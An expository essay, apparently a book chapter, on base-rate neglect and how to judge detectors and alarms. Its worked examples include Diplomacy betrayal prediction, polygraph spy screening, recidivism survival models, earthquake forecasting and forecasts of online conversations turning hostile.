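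Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made this neglect famous with *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told some people that a set of personality sketches described 70 lawyers and 30 engineers, and told others that the numbers were reversed. Both groups gave nearly the same estimates of the chance that a sketch described an engineer. When a sketch gave no clue to the person's profession, both groups put the chance at about 50%. But when people had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly, so they understood its relevance and seem to have dropped it once they had a description to think about.

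Jonathan Koehler argued in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered* (1996) that psychologists had drawn too strong a conclusion from such experiments. In most of the studies he reviewed, base rates had some influence on people's answers, and how much depended on how the experimenter presented the problem. He added that base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous or unreliable, so it is sometimes sensible to give them less weight than a textbook would. A Diplomacy player faces this problem when she isn't sure which reference class her ally belongs to. *Equating Inverse Probabilities* gives a less favourable account of the evidence, in which people used base rates only when the experimenter supplied them, and were then influenced even by irrelevant ones.

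The two sides disagree about how much weight people give to base rates, but neither claims that people usually give them the right weight. The wording of the problem also matters, and that finding is more useful to anyone who has to explain a detector's results. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage, in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), gave students 15 such problems. The students reasoned correctly in 16% to 28% of cases, depending on the version, when the problems used probabilities, and in 46% to 50% when the same problems used counts of people.

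Here is a version with probabilities. One percent of employees leak documents, and a test flags 80% of leakers and 10% of other employees. What is the chance that a flagged employee is a leaker?

The same problem can be stated in counts. Of 1,000 employees, ten leak documents, and the test flags eight of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 who don't leak any. How many of the 107 flagged employees are leakers?

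The second version is easier because the counts include the base rate, so the reader only has to divide 8 by 107. This works only if all the counts come from one population. "The test flags 80 of every 100 leakers and 10 of every 100 other employees" also uses whole numbers, but it leaves out the base rate, so readers may wrongly answer 80%. Even with counts from one population, the students reached only about half of their answers by correct reasoning, so it is safer to print the precision as well.

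### What the Diplomacy model's alarm is worth

The model that Niculae and colleagues trained on Diplomacy messages correctly classified 57% of seasons in a roughly balanced sample. The base rate of betrayal was lower in the full set of games: 35% for two-season friendships and 23% for those of ten seasons or more.

Suppose the model is right 57% of the time for both classes, so that it flags 57% of the alliances that will break and 43% of those that will last. Its likelihood ratio is then 57 / 43, or 1.33. Of 100 long alliances, 23 will break. The model flags 13 of those and 33 of the other 77, so 13 of its 46 alarms are right, or 28%. Of 100 two-season friendships, 35 will end. The model flags 20 of those and 28 of the other 65, so 20 of its 48 alarms are right, or about 42%.

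An alarm therefore raises the chance of betrayal from 23% to 28% in long alliances and from 35% to 42% in short ones. Since neither figure reaches 50%, a player who wanted only to be right as often as possible would ignore the model and always predict "no betrayal". She would be right 77% of the time about long alliances and 65% of the time about short ones, compared with 57% for the model.

This conversion assumes, among other things, that the model is equally accurate on betrayals and lasting alliances. That is a guess, because Niculae and colleagues don't report accuracy for each class, but the result hardly depends on it. If the model caught only 40% of betrayals and did well enough on lasting alliances to keep the same overall accuracy, an alarm would raise the two chances to 31% and 44%. If it caught 75%, an alarm would raise them to 27% and 40%.

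Other assumptions are harder to check. The 23% and 35% come from a looser definition of friendship than the one the model was tested on, and have no stated time limit for the betrayal. The calculation also treats the verdict on one season as a verdict on the whole alliance. The test used only matched friendships, and the messages of ordinary lasting friendships may be easier or harder to tell apart from those of friendships that end in betrayal.

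### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Security screening is a much harder case, because spies are far rarer than treacherous allies. The National Research Council illustrates this with a hypothetical agency that screens 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, using a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90. The Council believes real screening polygraphs cannot be that accurate.

| Share of spies the threshold catches | Spies flagged | Others flagged | Total flagged | Spies missed | Alarms that are right |
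|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 | 2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 5 | 340 | 345 | 5 | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2 | 39 | 41 | 8 | 4.9% |

If the scores of spies and other employees follow bell curves of equal width, a test with an AUROC of 0.90 would flag 1,657, 349 and 40 innocent people at the three thresholds, all close to the Council's counts. The odds form of Bayes' rule gives the same precision as those counts. At the 80% threshold the test flags 16% of innocent employees, so its likelihood ratio is 80/16, or 5, and odds of 1 to 999 that an employee is a spy become 5 to 999, a probability of 0.5%.

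The Council's text mistakenly gives 9,959 correct results out of 10,000 for the strictest threshold. That is the number of people who pass, including eight spies. The number of correct results is 9,953. Either way, the test is about 99.5% accurate, whereas declaring everybody innocent without testing them would be 99.9% accurate.

The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation. If half of 10,000 suspects are guilty, the 80% threshold flags 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 are guilty, so an alarm is right 83% of the time. An examiner who has spent a career on criminal cases could therefore truthfully report that people who fail are usually guilty, but would be badly wrong to assume the same about screening.

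If a test is less accurate, its alarms are right even less often. According to the National Academies' *False Positive Index Values for Polygraph Testing*, if the threshold catches half the spies, lowering the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.80 roughly triples the number of innocent people flagged for each spy caught. About one alarm in 250 would then be right.

Passing the test at the strict threshold is weak evidence that an employee is not a spy. One employee in 1,000 is a spy before the test, compared with eight in 9,959, or one in 1,245, among those who pass. The Council found a widespread belief among polygraph and counterintelligence officials that passing "cleared" a person, and it considered this belief itself dangerous.

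### Letting costs set the threshold

Even a precision of 0.5% can be good enough if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. The severity of the two errors determines how likely an event must be before an alarm is worth raising.

Suppose a case has a probability *P* of being an event. Raising an alarm does harm only if the case is harmless, so its expected harm is (1 − *P*) × the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent does harm only if the case is an event, so its expected harm is *P* × the cost of a miss. An alarm is the better choice when

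*P* / (1 − *P*) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss.

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag any case with more than a 1% chance of being an event. This threshold applies to each case separately. Precision is an average over all flagged cases, so it will usually be higher than 1%.

Applied to the agency with ten spies, the three thresholds can be compared by adding up the harm. Counting one falsely flagged employee as one unit, the best policy depends on how many units a missed spy costs:

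| Cost of a missed spy | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below about 20 | Flag nobody |
| 20 to 100 | Catch 20% of spies |
| 100 to 420 | Catch 50% |
| Above about 420 | Catch 80% |

These figures leave out the cost of testing 10,000 people, and they assume that investigators recognise every flagged spy. But they show what someone must believe to defend each threshold. A person who thinks a spy does as much damage as 1,000 wrongful investigations should want the 80% threshold, even though 199 of every 200 alarms will be false.

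The Council notes that a false alarm is much less harmful with applicants than with employees, who have learned skills specific to their jobs and whose colleagues may lose morale. Turning away a nuclear physicist is also a greater loss than turning away a baggage screener. The Council advises against reducing the question to one calculation, because people disagree about how to weigh, for example, morale in a laboratory against a slightly better chance of catching a spy. This objection is fair, but a table of break-even points mostly avoids it because readers can supply their own values.

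Making the check after an alarm less disruptive does more to make the alarm worth acting on than improving the detector does. With a precision of 8.3%, the defence against deepfakes intervenes about 12 times for each attack it stops. Making 12 short phone calls to confirm large transfers is a small burden for stopping one attack, but blocking 12 callers probably isn't worth it.

Even the weak Diplomacy model can be worth using when a betrayal does much more harm than a precaution. Suppose a player loses one point by guarding a border, and guarding prevents a betrayal that would lose her four. She should guard whenever the chance of betrayal is above 25%. In a long alliance the chance is 23%, so she wouldn't guard unless the model gave an alarm, which raises the chance to 28%. When there is no alarm, the chance is 18%. Over 100 such alliances, she would lose 92 points by never guarding, 100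 by always guarding, and about 86 by following the model. The model therefore helps her slightly, even though it is less accurate than always predicting loyalty.

### When a second test helps

If a single alarm is rarely right, an obvious remedy is to test the flagged people again. Bayes' rule then applies twice, and the odds after the first alarm become the odds before the second test.

At the 80% threshold, the polygraph flags eight spies and 1,598 other employees. A second test with the same error rates would flag, on average, 6.4 of those spies and 256 of the others, which raises precision from 0.5% to 2.4%. A third would leave about five spies and 41 others, so one alarm in nine would be right. Each round also misses a fifth of the remaining spies.

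This calculation assumes that the tests make independent errors, so that among both innocent people and spies, those who failed the first test are no more likely than the rest of their group to fail the second. But innocent people may fail a polygraph because they are anxious about being falsely accused, and they will probably be just as anxious next time. If half of the 1,598 innocent people fail again, 799 remain alongside the 6.4 spies, and precision rises only to 0.8%. Having a colleague rescore the same charts raises precision even less, since examiners usually agree about a chart whether or not they are right.

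A researcher has to measure the second test's likelihood ratio among the people the first test flagged, because a figure from the general population will usually be too high.

The Council distinguishes this serial approach from parallel testing, in which an alarm on any one test is enough. With two independent polygraphs, parallel testing would catch 9.6 of the ten spies but flag about 2,940 innocent people. Parallel testing suits someone worried above all about misses, while serial testing suits someone with too many false alarms.

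Repeated testing might also catch a spy who passes the first time. Robert Hanssen spied for 15 years while working at the FBI. If he had taken three independent tests, each with a 20% chance of detecting him, he would have had a 51% chance of passing all three. His chances would have been higher if whatever helped him pass one test also helped him pass the others.

A second test is most likely to make different errors if it uses a different kind of evidence. Ho and colleagues describe a case in which someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the recipient foiled the attempt by asking a question that relied on knowledge he shared with the real executive. A more convincing synthetic voice would not have helped the impostor answer it. By contrast, two lie-detecting probes trained on the same examples are likely to share many false alarms.

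An independent screen can also come before the polygraph. If it removed 90% of the innocent employees and none of the spies, the polygraph would flag eight spies and about 160 others at the 80% threshold, and precision would rise to 4.8%. The Council knew of no test accurate enough to follow the polygraph, so the second stage would have to be a detailed investigation.

### The case for polygraph screening

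Defenders of polygraph screening can accept all of this arithmetic, because much of their case doesn't depend on how often an alarm is right.

They argue that the test deters spies. Officials told the Council that the handlers of John Walker, a naval officer who spied for the Soviet Union, had instructed him to refuse any promotion to a post that required a polygraph, and to retire if he couldn't avoid one. If this is true, the polygraph requirement kept him out of such posts even though he never took the test.

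They also argue that the test produces admissions. The US Department of Defense reported cases in which its examiners uncovered significant information that earlier interviews and investigations had missed. In most of these cases, the person disclosed it while talking to the examiner.

A third argument is that the polygraph can serve as a first stage of screening, since it costs much less than a full investigation. Under the Department of Energy's rules, a failed test alone could not justify action against an employee. On this view, a false alarm causes an innocent person some inconvenience and takes up some of the agency investigators' time.

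The Council took deterrence and admissions seriously but considered them separately from accuracy. In a 1978 experiment, researchers gave students advance information about a test and later asked whether they had received any. Of 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with one of 20 who were not connected. People confess when they believe a machine can detect lies, so their admissions aren't evidence that it can. The Council also thought some deterrent effect was likely, but it found no direct research, only anecdotes and studies of other kinds of surveillance.

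In answer to the first-stage argument, the Council argues that agencies can't screen thoroughly and also investigate only a few people. A threshold that catches most spies produces hundreds of false alarms for each spy caught. The Council cites a report that the CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left officers effectively suspended, some for years. Agencies appeared to avoid this by flagging very few people. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 290 people, or 3%, reacted significantly or disclosed something substantive. Most spies would pass at a threshold that lenient.

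The Council concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening in federal agencies". Deterrence could still justify screening with an inaccurate test, but making that case requires an estimate of how many people the polygraph deters, and nobody had one. The argument from admissions would be easier to settle, because an agency could randomly assign some employees to an interview without the machine and compare what the two groups disclose.

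American agencies still use the polygraph to look for spies among their own staff, and in 2025 the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI also used it to find out which employees had leaked information to journalists. In such a search, the chance that an alarm is right depends mostly on how many people the agency tests. If 20 people saw a leaked document and one of them passed it on, the Council's hypothetical test at the 80% threshold would flag about three innocent people, and an alarm would have a 21% chance of being right. If the agency tested 1,000 employees to find the same leaker, the test would flag about 160 innocent people, and an alarm would have a 0.5% chance of being right.

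## Predicting when a betrayal comes

A Diplomacy player who knows that her ally will probably attack at some point still doesn't know which season to guard her border. For that she needs the hazard, the probability that the betrayal comes this season given that it hasn't come yet. The hazard is the product of two other probabilities:

P(betrayal now) = P(betrayal ever) × P(betrayal now, given that it comes).

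"Ever" means before the game ends, and all three terms refer to an alliance that has survived so far. If an ally has a 30% chance of eventually attacking, and an ally who is going to attack has a one-in-seven chance of doing so this season, the hazard is 0.30 / 7, or 4.3%.

A model can be good at predicting whether a betrayal will come and useless at predicting when, or the reverse. Suppose 100 alliances each last seven seasons, and 30 of them then end in betrayal. A "whether" model flags those 30 alliances but can't distinguish between their seasons, so it raises an alarm in all 210 seasons. A "when" model flags the last season before each betrayal, but it also flags one season in each of the other 70 alliances because the same signs appear there.

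| | "Whether" model | "When" model |
|---|---|---|
| Telling which alliances will break | Perfect | Chance |
| Telling which season is the last, in alliances that break | Chance | Perfect |
| Alarms in all 700 seasons | 210 | 100 |
| Alarms in the right season | 30 (14%) | 30 (30%) |

A researcher who ran only one of the two tests would think one model perfect and the other worthless, although in a real game most of the alarms from both would be false.

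In the Diplomacy messages, some signs help predict whether a player will betray an ally and others help predict when, and the two can conflict. Niculae and colleagues found that players who wrote more sentences per message were more likely to betray their ally eventually, but less likely to do so right away. Politeness helped predict only the timing. Betrayers were more polite than their victims earlier in the friendship and less polite just before the attack, so the difference mostly cancelled out over the whole friendship.

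### The Diplomacy timing test

To test timing, Niculae and colleagues used only alliances that lasted at least four seasons and ended in betrayal. The model had to distinguish the season just before the last friendly act from all earlier seasons. These target seasons made up 14% of the total, which implies that each alliance contributed about seven seasons on average.

The best model had an F1 of 0.31 and an MCC of 0.17. At a base rate of 14%, calling every season the last one gives an F1 of 0.25, tossing a coin gives 0.22, and guessing "last" 14% of the time gives 0.14. The model's F1 was more than double the lowest of these baselines but only 0.06 above the highest. Niculae and colleagues report that the result was significantly better than chance, but they don't say which baseline they meant for F1.

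They don't give the model's recall or precision. The F1, the MCC and the base rate should be enough to reconstruct the table, but the equation that connects them is quadratic and has two solutions. For every 1,000 seasons, 140 of them targets, these are:

| | Cautious model | Eager model |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 60 | 102 |
| Misses | 80 | 38 |
| False alarms | 188 | 417 |
| Correct passes | 672 | 443 |
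| Recall | 43% | 73% |
| False positive rate | 22% | 48% |
| Precision | 24% | 20% |

Both columns give an F1 of 0.31 and an MCC of 0.17, but one adviser raises an alarm in a quarter of all seasons and misses most betrayals, while the other raises an alarm in more than half and catches nearly three betrayals in four. The possible range is even wider because the published figures are rounded. Recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 91%, and precision from about 18% to 28%. The reconstruction also assumes that both scores come from one pooled table, but they may instead be averages over several rounds of testing.

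Precision is therefore the more certain of the two figures. In alliances that are certain to break, roughly one alarm in four or five comes in the right season, compared with one in seven for random alarms.

Niculae and colleagues found that 39% of the false alarms fell within two seasons of the last friendly act, and they suggest that the warning signs sometimes appear slightly early. But an average alliance has only about six seasons besides the target season, and one or two of those are that close to the end, depending on how one counts. Random false alarms would therefore fall there 16% to 33% of the time, so the observed 39% may be only slightly above chance.

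Counting these near misses as correct would raise the model's precision to between 51% and 54%. The chance baseline would rise too. The target would include two or three seasons out of about seven, so random alarms would be right 28% to 42% of the time.

### Putting the lasting alliances back

The precision figures above assume that the alliance will break, which no player knows in advance. If 30% of alliances end in betrayal, and lasting alliances are about as long as broken ones, only 0.30 × 14%, or about 4%, of all seasons are targets. The 30% is between the rates that Niculae and colleagues found for long friendships (23%) and short ones (35%).

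For every 1,000 seasons from broken alliances, there are now another 2,333 from lasting ones. If the model raises false alarms in these added seasons at the same rate as before, the cautious version raises 510 more and the eager version 1,131 more. The hits stay at 60 and 102, so precision falls to 8% for the cautious version and 6% for the eager one.

Nobody has tested the assumed rate of false alarms in lasting alliances. The true rate may be lower, because lasting alliances may look less like the eve of a betrayal than the early seasons of doomed alliances do. At half the assumed rate, precision would be 9% to 12%. But the model was trained on no lasting alliances, so it could equally treat some ordinary feature of a long, settled partnership as a warning sign. If the rate were 50% higher than assumed, precision would be 5% to 6%.

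Waiting until the "whether" model also raises an alarm would help only a little. With a likelihood ratio of 1.33, that alarm raises the chance of an eventual betrayal from 30% to about 36%. Using 36% instead of 30% in the calculation above gives a precision of 7% to 10%. The hazard is so low that a betrayal next season is unlikely even after both alarms.

### Beating the clock

A timing model should outperform a rule based only on elapsed time. Because Niculae and colleagues dropped friendships shorter than four seasons, the target season can't be among an alliance's first two, or its first three if the season of the last friendly act counts as the target. A rule that flags every later season would catch every betrayal. With about seven seasons per alliance, its F1 would be 0.33 or 0.39, respectively, compared with the model's 0.31.

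This estimate assumes that the allies exchanged messages in nearly all of their early seasons, since the data may omit silent seasons. A real player also couldn't use the rule, because she can't know in advance that her alliance will reach a fourth season. But the rule shows how easily the choice of cases can make timing predictable.

The model may also have learned to recognize older alliances rather than coming betrayals. Niculae and colleagues didn't give the model an alliance's age, but the messages may reveal it. Allies may write less formally as they get to know each other, or make more requests as the game gets complicated, whether or not a betrayal is coming. The timing test compares late seasons with early ones, so any gradual change in how allies write could help the model. The "whether" test avoided this problem because the researchers had matched broken and lasting alliances on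 length. Running the timing model on lasting alliances of the same age would show whether it also predicts betrayal more often as those alliances get older.

Another baseline is a set of random alarms that covers as many seasons as the model's alarms. Random alarms that cover a quarter of all seasons will catch a quarter of the betrayals on average. The cautious version of the Diplomacy model covers 25% of the seasons in broken alliances and catches 43% of the betrayals. The eager version covers 52% and catches 73%.

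Seismologists use this comparison to judge earthquake predictions, because almost any alarm will succeed if it covers enough territory for long enough. They plot it on a Molchan diagram, which shows the share of events missed on the vertical axis and the share of space and time under alarm on the horizontal axis (Molchan 2008, *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*). A forecaster who never raises an alarm misses every event and is at the top left, while one who keeps the alarm on everywhere is at the bottom right. Random alarms fall on the straight line between these corners, and a useful forecaster falls below it.

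Lowering the threshold traces a path from one corner of the plot to the opposite one, as with an ROC curve. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025), the area above this path measures skill, and random guessing scores 0.5.

A single point on the diagram gives two other scores, both defined in *ANADEF* (2026), a paper on an earthquake alarm:

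- The probability gain is recall divided by the share of time under alarm. It is 1.7 for the cautious Diplomacy model and 1.4 for the eager one. Multiplying it by the base rate gives precision.
- The probability difference is recall minus the share of time under alarm, which is 0.18 for the cautious model and 0.21 for the eager one. It equals Peirce's score multiplied by the share of harmless cases, so the two are almost the same when events are rare.

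The scores rank the versions differently. The gain tends to be higher for forecasters who raise few alarms, and luck can make it very large when the alarms cover little time. A forecaster whose alarms cover 1% of the seasons and happen to catch one betrayal out of ten has a gain of 10.

Zechar and Jordan (2008) note in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions* that the binomial distribution is enough to test whether a single set of alarms did better than chance. For example, if alarms cover a quarter of the time and catch 9 of 20 betrayals, random alarms covering as much time would have about a 4% chance of catching at least as many.

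But beating random alarms may only show that the forecaster knows where earthquakes usually happen. One remedy is to weight each place on the horizontal axis by its past rate of earthquakes rather than by its area, so that an alarm in Japan takes up far more of the axis than one in Ireland. Molchan and Romashkova (2010), in *Earthquake prediction analysis*, prefer this weighting, though they show that uncertainty about the rates makes a forecaster's skill harder to estimate. For alliances, the equivalent is to weight each season by the usual hazard of betrayal for alliances of that age. A rule based only on elapsed time then lies on the diagonal, and anything below the diagonal reflects additional information.

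*Testing earthquake predictions* (2008) argues against using a random model of earthquakes as the baseline at all. A forecaster may beat the model only because real earthquakes don't follow it exactly. The paper recommends taking the earthquakes as they happened and checking whether a simple automatic rule would have predicted them just as well. In Diplomacy, the rule might be to predict a betrayal whenever an ally has an army next to an undefended territory. A language model that reads every message but can't beat this rule is of little use to the player.

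Whichever baseline researchers choose, they have to decide beforehand how long a period each alarm covers. "He will attack within ten seasons" is much easier to get right than "he will attack next season", and if the period is long enough, the prediction only tests whether he will attack, not when.

### Alliances that never break

Statisticians' basic tool for studying how long things last is the survival function S(*t*), the share of cases in which an event, such as a betrayal, hasn't happened by time *t*. Many standard models assume that S(*t*) eventually falls to zero, which means the event happens in every case if one waits long enough. That assumption suits light bulbs better than alliances, because some alliances would never end in betrayal.

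A split-population model allows for both kinds. If π is the share of cases in which the event will eventually happen, and S₀(*t*) is the survival function for those cases alone, then

S(*t*) = 1 − π + πS₀(*t*).

The first part, 1 − π, is the share that will never break, and the second is the share that will break but hasn't yet. The model therefore estimates whether a break will happen separately from when it will happen, and a researcher can let different characteristics affect each.

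The formula has a consequence that is easy to misread. Suppose 30 of 100 alliances will eventually break, and each of those 30 has a constant one-in-seven chance of breaking in any season it reaches. The lasting alliances have no chance at all. The numbers then develop as follows:

| Seasons survived | Alliances left | Of these, will break | Chance of eventual betrayal | Hazard next season |
|---|---|---|---|---|
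| 0 | 100 | 30 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 84 | 14 | 17% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 76 | 6 | 8% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 71 | 1 | 2% | 0.3% |

The hazard falls by more than 90%, although no alliance becomes safer, because the treacherous allies drop out and leave a group made up mostly of loyal ones. Niculae and colleagues found that friendships with a long history were less likely to end, which they describe as intuitive. This kind of sorting could produce the same figures even if cooperation did not strengthen friendships, though it may well do so. Either way, a player in her tenth season has good reason to worry less than she did in her first.

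In *Predicting Criminal Recidivism Using "Split Population" Survival Time Models* (1987), Schmidt and Witte applied the idea to people released from North Carolina prisons between July 1977 and June 1978. They had complete records for 4,618 people and knew who had returned to prison in the state over the next 70 to 81 months. They fitted their models to a third of the records and checked the predictions on the rest.

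The hazard of returning to prison rose briefly after release and then fell steeply. Schmidt and Witte first tried five standard survival curves that did not separate prisoners who would eventually return from those who never would, and none fitted well. Four of the five implied that between 78% and 94% of the prisoners would return within 25 years. Adding a parameter π, the share who would ever return, to one of these curves reduced its largest error in predicting the share who had returned by a given date from 3.7 percentage points to 0.5. The improved model estimated π at 45%.

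Schmidt and Witte then let personal characteristics affect the two parts separately. Race and sex predicted only whether people would return, while two facts about the type of their previous offence predicted only when. Studying only who had returned by the end, or only the timing among those who did, would therefore have missed some of these effects. They predicted returns more accurately than earlier researchers had, but in their opinion still not accurately enough to justify imprisoning people because of a prediction.

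### When the observation stops early

Some of the prisoners who hadn't returned after 70 months would return later. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that observation stopped before the event was seen or ruled out. An AI agent's run is censored if the operator stops it at a time limit, and so is an alliance if the players abandon the game.

Counting censored cases as lasting alliances and leaving them out both give the wrong betrayal rate. A researcher who watched the 100 alliances in the table for ten seasons would see 24 betrayals and 76 alliances still intact. The true betrayal rate is 30%, but she would get 24% if she counted all 76 as lasting and 100% if she left them out.

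For relationships with no betrayal in the ten seasons observed, a survival model uses only the fact that they lasted at least that long. In a split-population model, the probability of that is 1 − π + πS₀(10), or about 76% with the numbers above. Fitting the model means choosing π and S₀ to make the observed betrayals and survivals together as probable as possible.

The estimate of π still depends on how long the researcher watches. After only a few seasons, the data can't distinguish an alliance that will never break from one that will break late, so the estimate comes mostly from the assumed shape of S₀. Schmidt and Witte had nearly six years of data, and they checked their estimate of 45% against a few studies with very long follow-ups, which suggested about 50%.

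The simplest way to estimate a hazard is to give each case one row per period and mark the row in which the event happens. A censored case has rows only until observation ends, and the hazard at each age is the share of that age's rows with an event. *Discrete time survival models in python* does this for about 13,000 people released from prison and finds that almost 1.4% of them reoffended in the first week. Any classifier that outputs probabilities can be trained on such rows to predict hazards.

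A classifier of this kind needs a measure that accounts for time. An ordinary AUROC, calculated over all the rows at once, compares a betrayal in season twelve with a quiet season two, so a model that uses only an alliance's age can get above 0.5. A time-dependent AUROC compares alliances of the same age. For season five, it takes the alliances that reached that season and gives the probability that one that breaks then has a higher score than one that survives the season. A model that uses only age gives all these alliances the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

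A second version of this measure compares alliances that have broken by the end of season five with those that haven't. It suits a player who cares whether the betrayal comes by a given date, while the first version suits one who decides each season whether to guard her border. In both versions, researchers have to adjust for censored cases.

Even a time-dependent AUROC doesn't separate "when" from "whether". In the 100 alliances above, a model that identified the 30 treacherous allies but couldn't predict when they would betray would score 0.87 in the first season, because AUROC compares that season's betrayers with the remaining allies, most of whom are loyal. To measure timing alone, a researcher would have to calculate the score among broken alliances only, as Niculae and colleagues did with F1, and report the result for all alliances alongside it.

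### Forecasting hostile conversations

Researchers have studied timing more in online arguments than in betrayals. The task is to read a conversation one comment at a time and warn of a personal attack before it happens. *Conversations Gone Awry* (2018) introduced a simpler form of the task, which is to read the opening of a civil conversation and predict whether it will later turn hostile. People did this with 72% accuracy.

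Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, pointed out that real forecasters don't know when a conversation will end or turn hostile, so after every comment they have to choose between acting and waiting. The paper faulted several earlier studies, including the 2015 Diplomacy study that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had worked on, for assuming that the time of the event was known. That study's "whether" test used messages up to the last friendly act, which nobody could have known was the last at the time.

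Their own model, a neural network, estimated the probability of an attack after each comment. They tested it on 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors and 6,842 from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debate. Half the conversations in each set ended in an attack, or in a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness. If the probability exceeded the threshold after any comment, they counted that as a prediction of an attack.

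This rule gives the model many chances to be wrong. The model classified 66.5% of the Wikipedia conversations correctly and caught 77% of the attacks, but it also raised an alarm in 44% of the conversations that stayed civil. On ChangeMyView, the false alarm rate was 51%. A false alarm rate of only 9% per comment would produce a rate of roughly 44% over six comments, if the errors were independent. The same problem arises when an operator investigates an AI run after a single alarm.

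Part of the difficulty comes from training. *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment* (2021) observes that such models are trained on conversations cut off just before the attack, so they learn to recognise when the next comment will be hostile. In the test, they have to predict whether any later comment will be hostile.

In *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (2025), Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues tested 13 models on a larger set of 19,578 ChangeMyView conversations. The most accurate, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2, was right 71% of the time. It caught 76% of the attacks and raised a false alarm in 34% of the civil conversations. If one conversation in 20 turned hostile instead of one in two, only about 10% of its alarms would be right. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil had already warned that attacks are much rarer in practice than in their data, so a model used in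 practice would need a stricter threshold.

### Acting or waiting

Tension in an argument often rises and then falls again. In *Wait! There's a Way Out*, Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2026) therefore separate estimating the risk from deciding whether to raise an alarm, two steps that earlier models had combined. To see how people make that decision, they had nine volunteers read conversations one comment at a time and choose after each comment whether to raise an alarm or read on.

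After some practice, the volunteers were about as accurate as the best model but made different mistakes. They caught 56% of the attacks and raised false alarms in 15.6% of the civil conversations, compared with a false-alarm rate of 36.2% for the model on the same sample. The 15.6% comes from seven false alarms in 45 judgments, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 30%, but even 30% is below the model's rate.

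The volunteers seemed to sense when an argument would calm down. The model's estimate of the risk fell immediately after only 24% of their alarms, compared with 61% of the model's. They weren't simply waiting for stronger signs, because the average estimated risk when they raised an alarm was 0.61, lower than the 0.72 at which the model raised its alarms.

Kim and colleagues tried to copy this. When the estimated risk crosses the threshold, their system generates ten possible next replies and estimates the risk again after each. If at least eight of them would bring the risk back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. On the full test set, this reduced the false positive rate from 34.3% to 26.7% and recall from 76% to 68%, and left accuracy at 70.9%.

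Raising the ordinary model's threshold achieves most of that improvement without simulating any replies. When its false positive rate was 26.7%, its recall was 66.8%, so the simulated replies added less than two percentage points of recall. The comparison slightly favors the ordinary model, because the researchers chose its threshold by looking at the test results. Still, deciding when to wait seems to have helped much less than the fall in false positives alone would suggest.

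### Scoring early and revised warnings

An early warning gives moderators more time to act, so studies of this task report the horizon, the average number of comments between the first alarm and the attack. In the 2019 study, the horizon was about three comments on Wikipedia and four on ChangeMyView. In more than half of the Wikipedia conversations, the first alarm came at least three hours before the attack.

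The horizon needs its own baseline because it is measured only on attacks that the model caught and ignores false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at the first comment of every conversation has the longest possible horizon. Of the 13 models that Tran and colleagues compared, the 2019 network had the longest horizon, at 4.7 comments, partly because it raised alarms more readily. It also had the lowest accuracy and the most false alarms.

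Tran and colleagues also wanted to credit models for withdrawing false alarms. Under the usual rule, the first alarm counts as the model's final prediction, even if its estimate drops again two comments later. Their recovery score is the share of all conversations in which the model raised a false alarm and had withdrawn it by the end, minus the share in which it withdrew a correct one. Gemma 2 scored 8.4 − 6.6 = 1.8 percentage points. Mistral 7B, which was almost equally accurate, scored 2.9, and Tran and colleagues suggest that it may suit live use better.

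This score has a similar weakness, since a model can only withdraw false alarms that it has raised. The 2019 network had the best recovery score, 4.9 points, because it had so many false alarms to correct. Gemma 2 ranks above it when the score is divided by the number of false alarms, having withdrawn about 49% of them compared with the network's 43% or so.

The amount of warning a person needs depends on what they have to do. Ho and colleagues, writing about deepfake fraud, time warnings relative to the decision point, the moment when the victim can complete the action the attacker wants. Their decision margin is the time of the decision point minus the time of the intervention. If a warning appears one minute after an employee has transferred the money, the margin is negative and the defence gets no credit, even though it correctly identified the fake. An average delay doesn't show whether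 warnings came in time, because a 30-second delay may be early enough in one call and too late in another.

Some employees would have refused to pay even without a warning, so Ho and colleagues also recommend comparing the result with that of a group that has no defence.

In Diplomacy, the decision point comes when the players submit their orders. The average season in the online games lasted nine days, so an alarm one season ahead gives the victim plenty of time to move an army. But a model that needs all of a season's messages can't raise an alarm until the players have stopped talking, which may be only minutes before the orders are due.

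Alarms can also come too early, and neither the horizon nor the decision margin penalises that. A player who receives a correct warning ten seasons before the attack may spend all ten guarding her border, and lose more than she would have lost in the betrayal. A Molchan diagram does penalise an early alarm if it stays on until the attack, because every season under alarm moves the forecaster's point further to the right.
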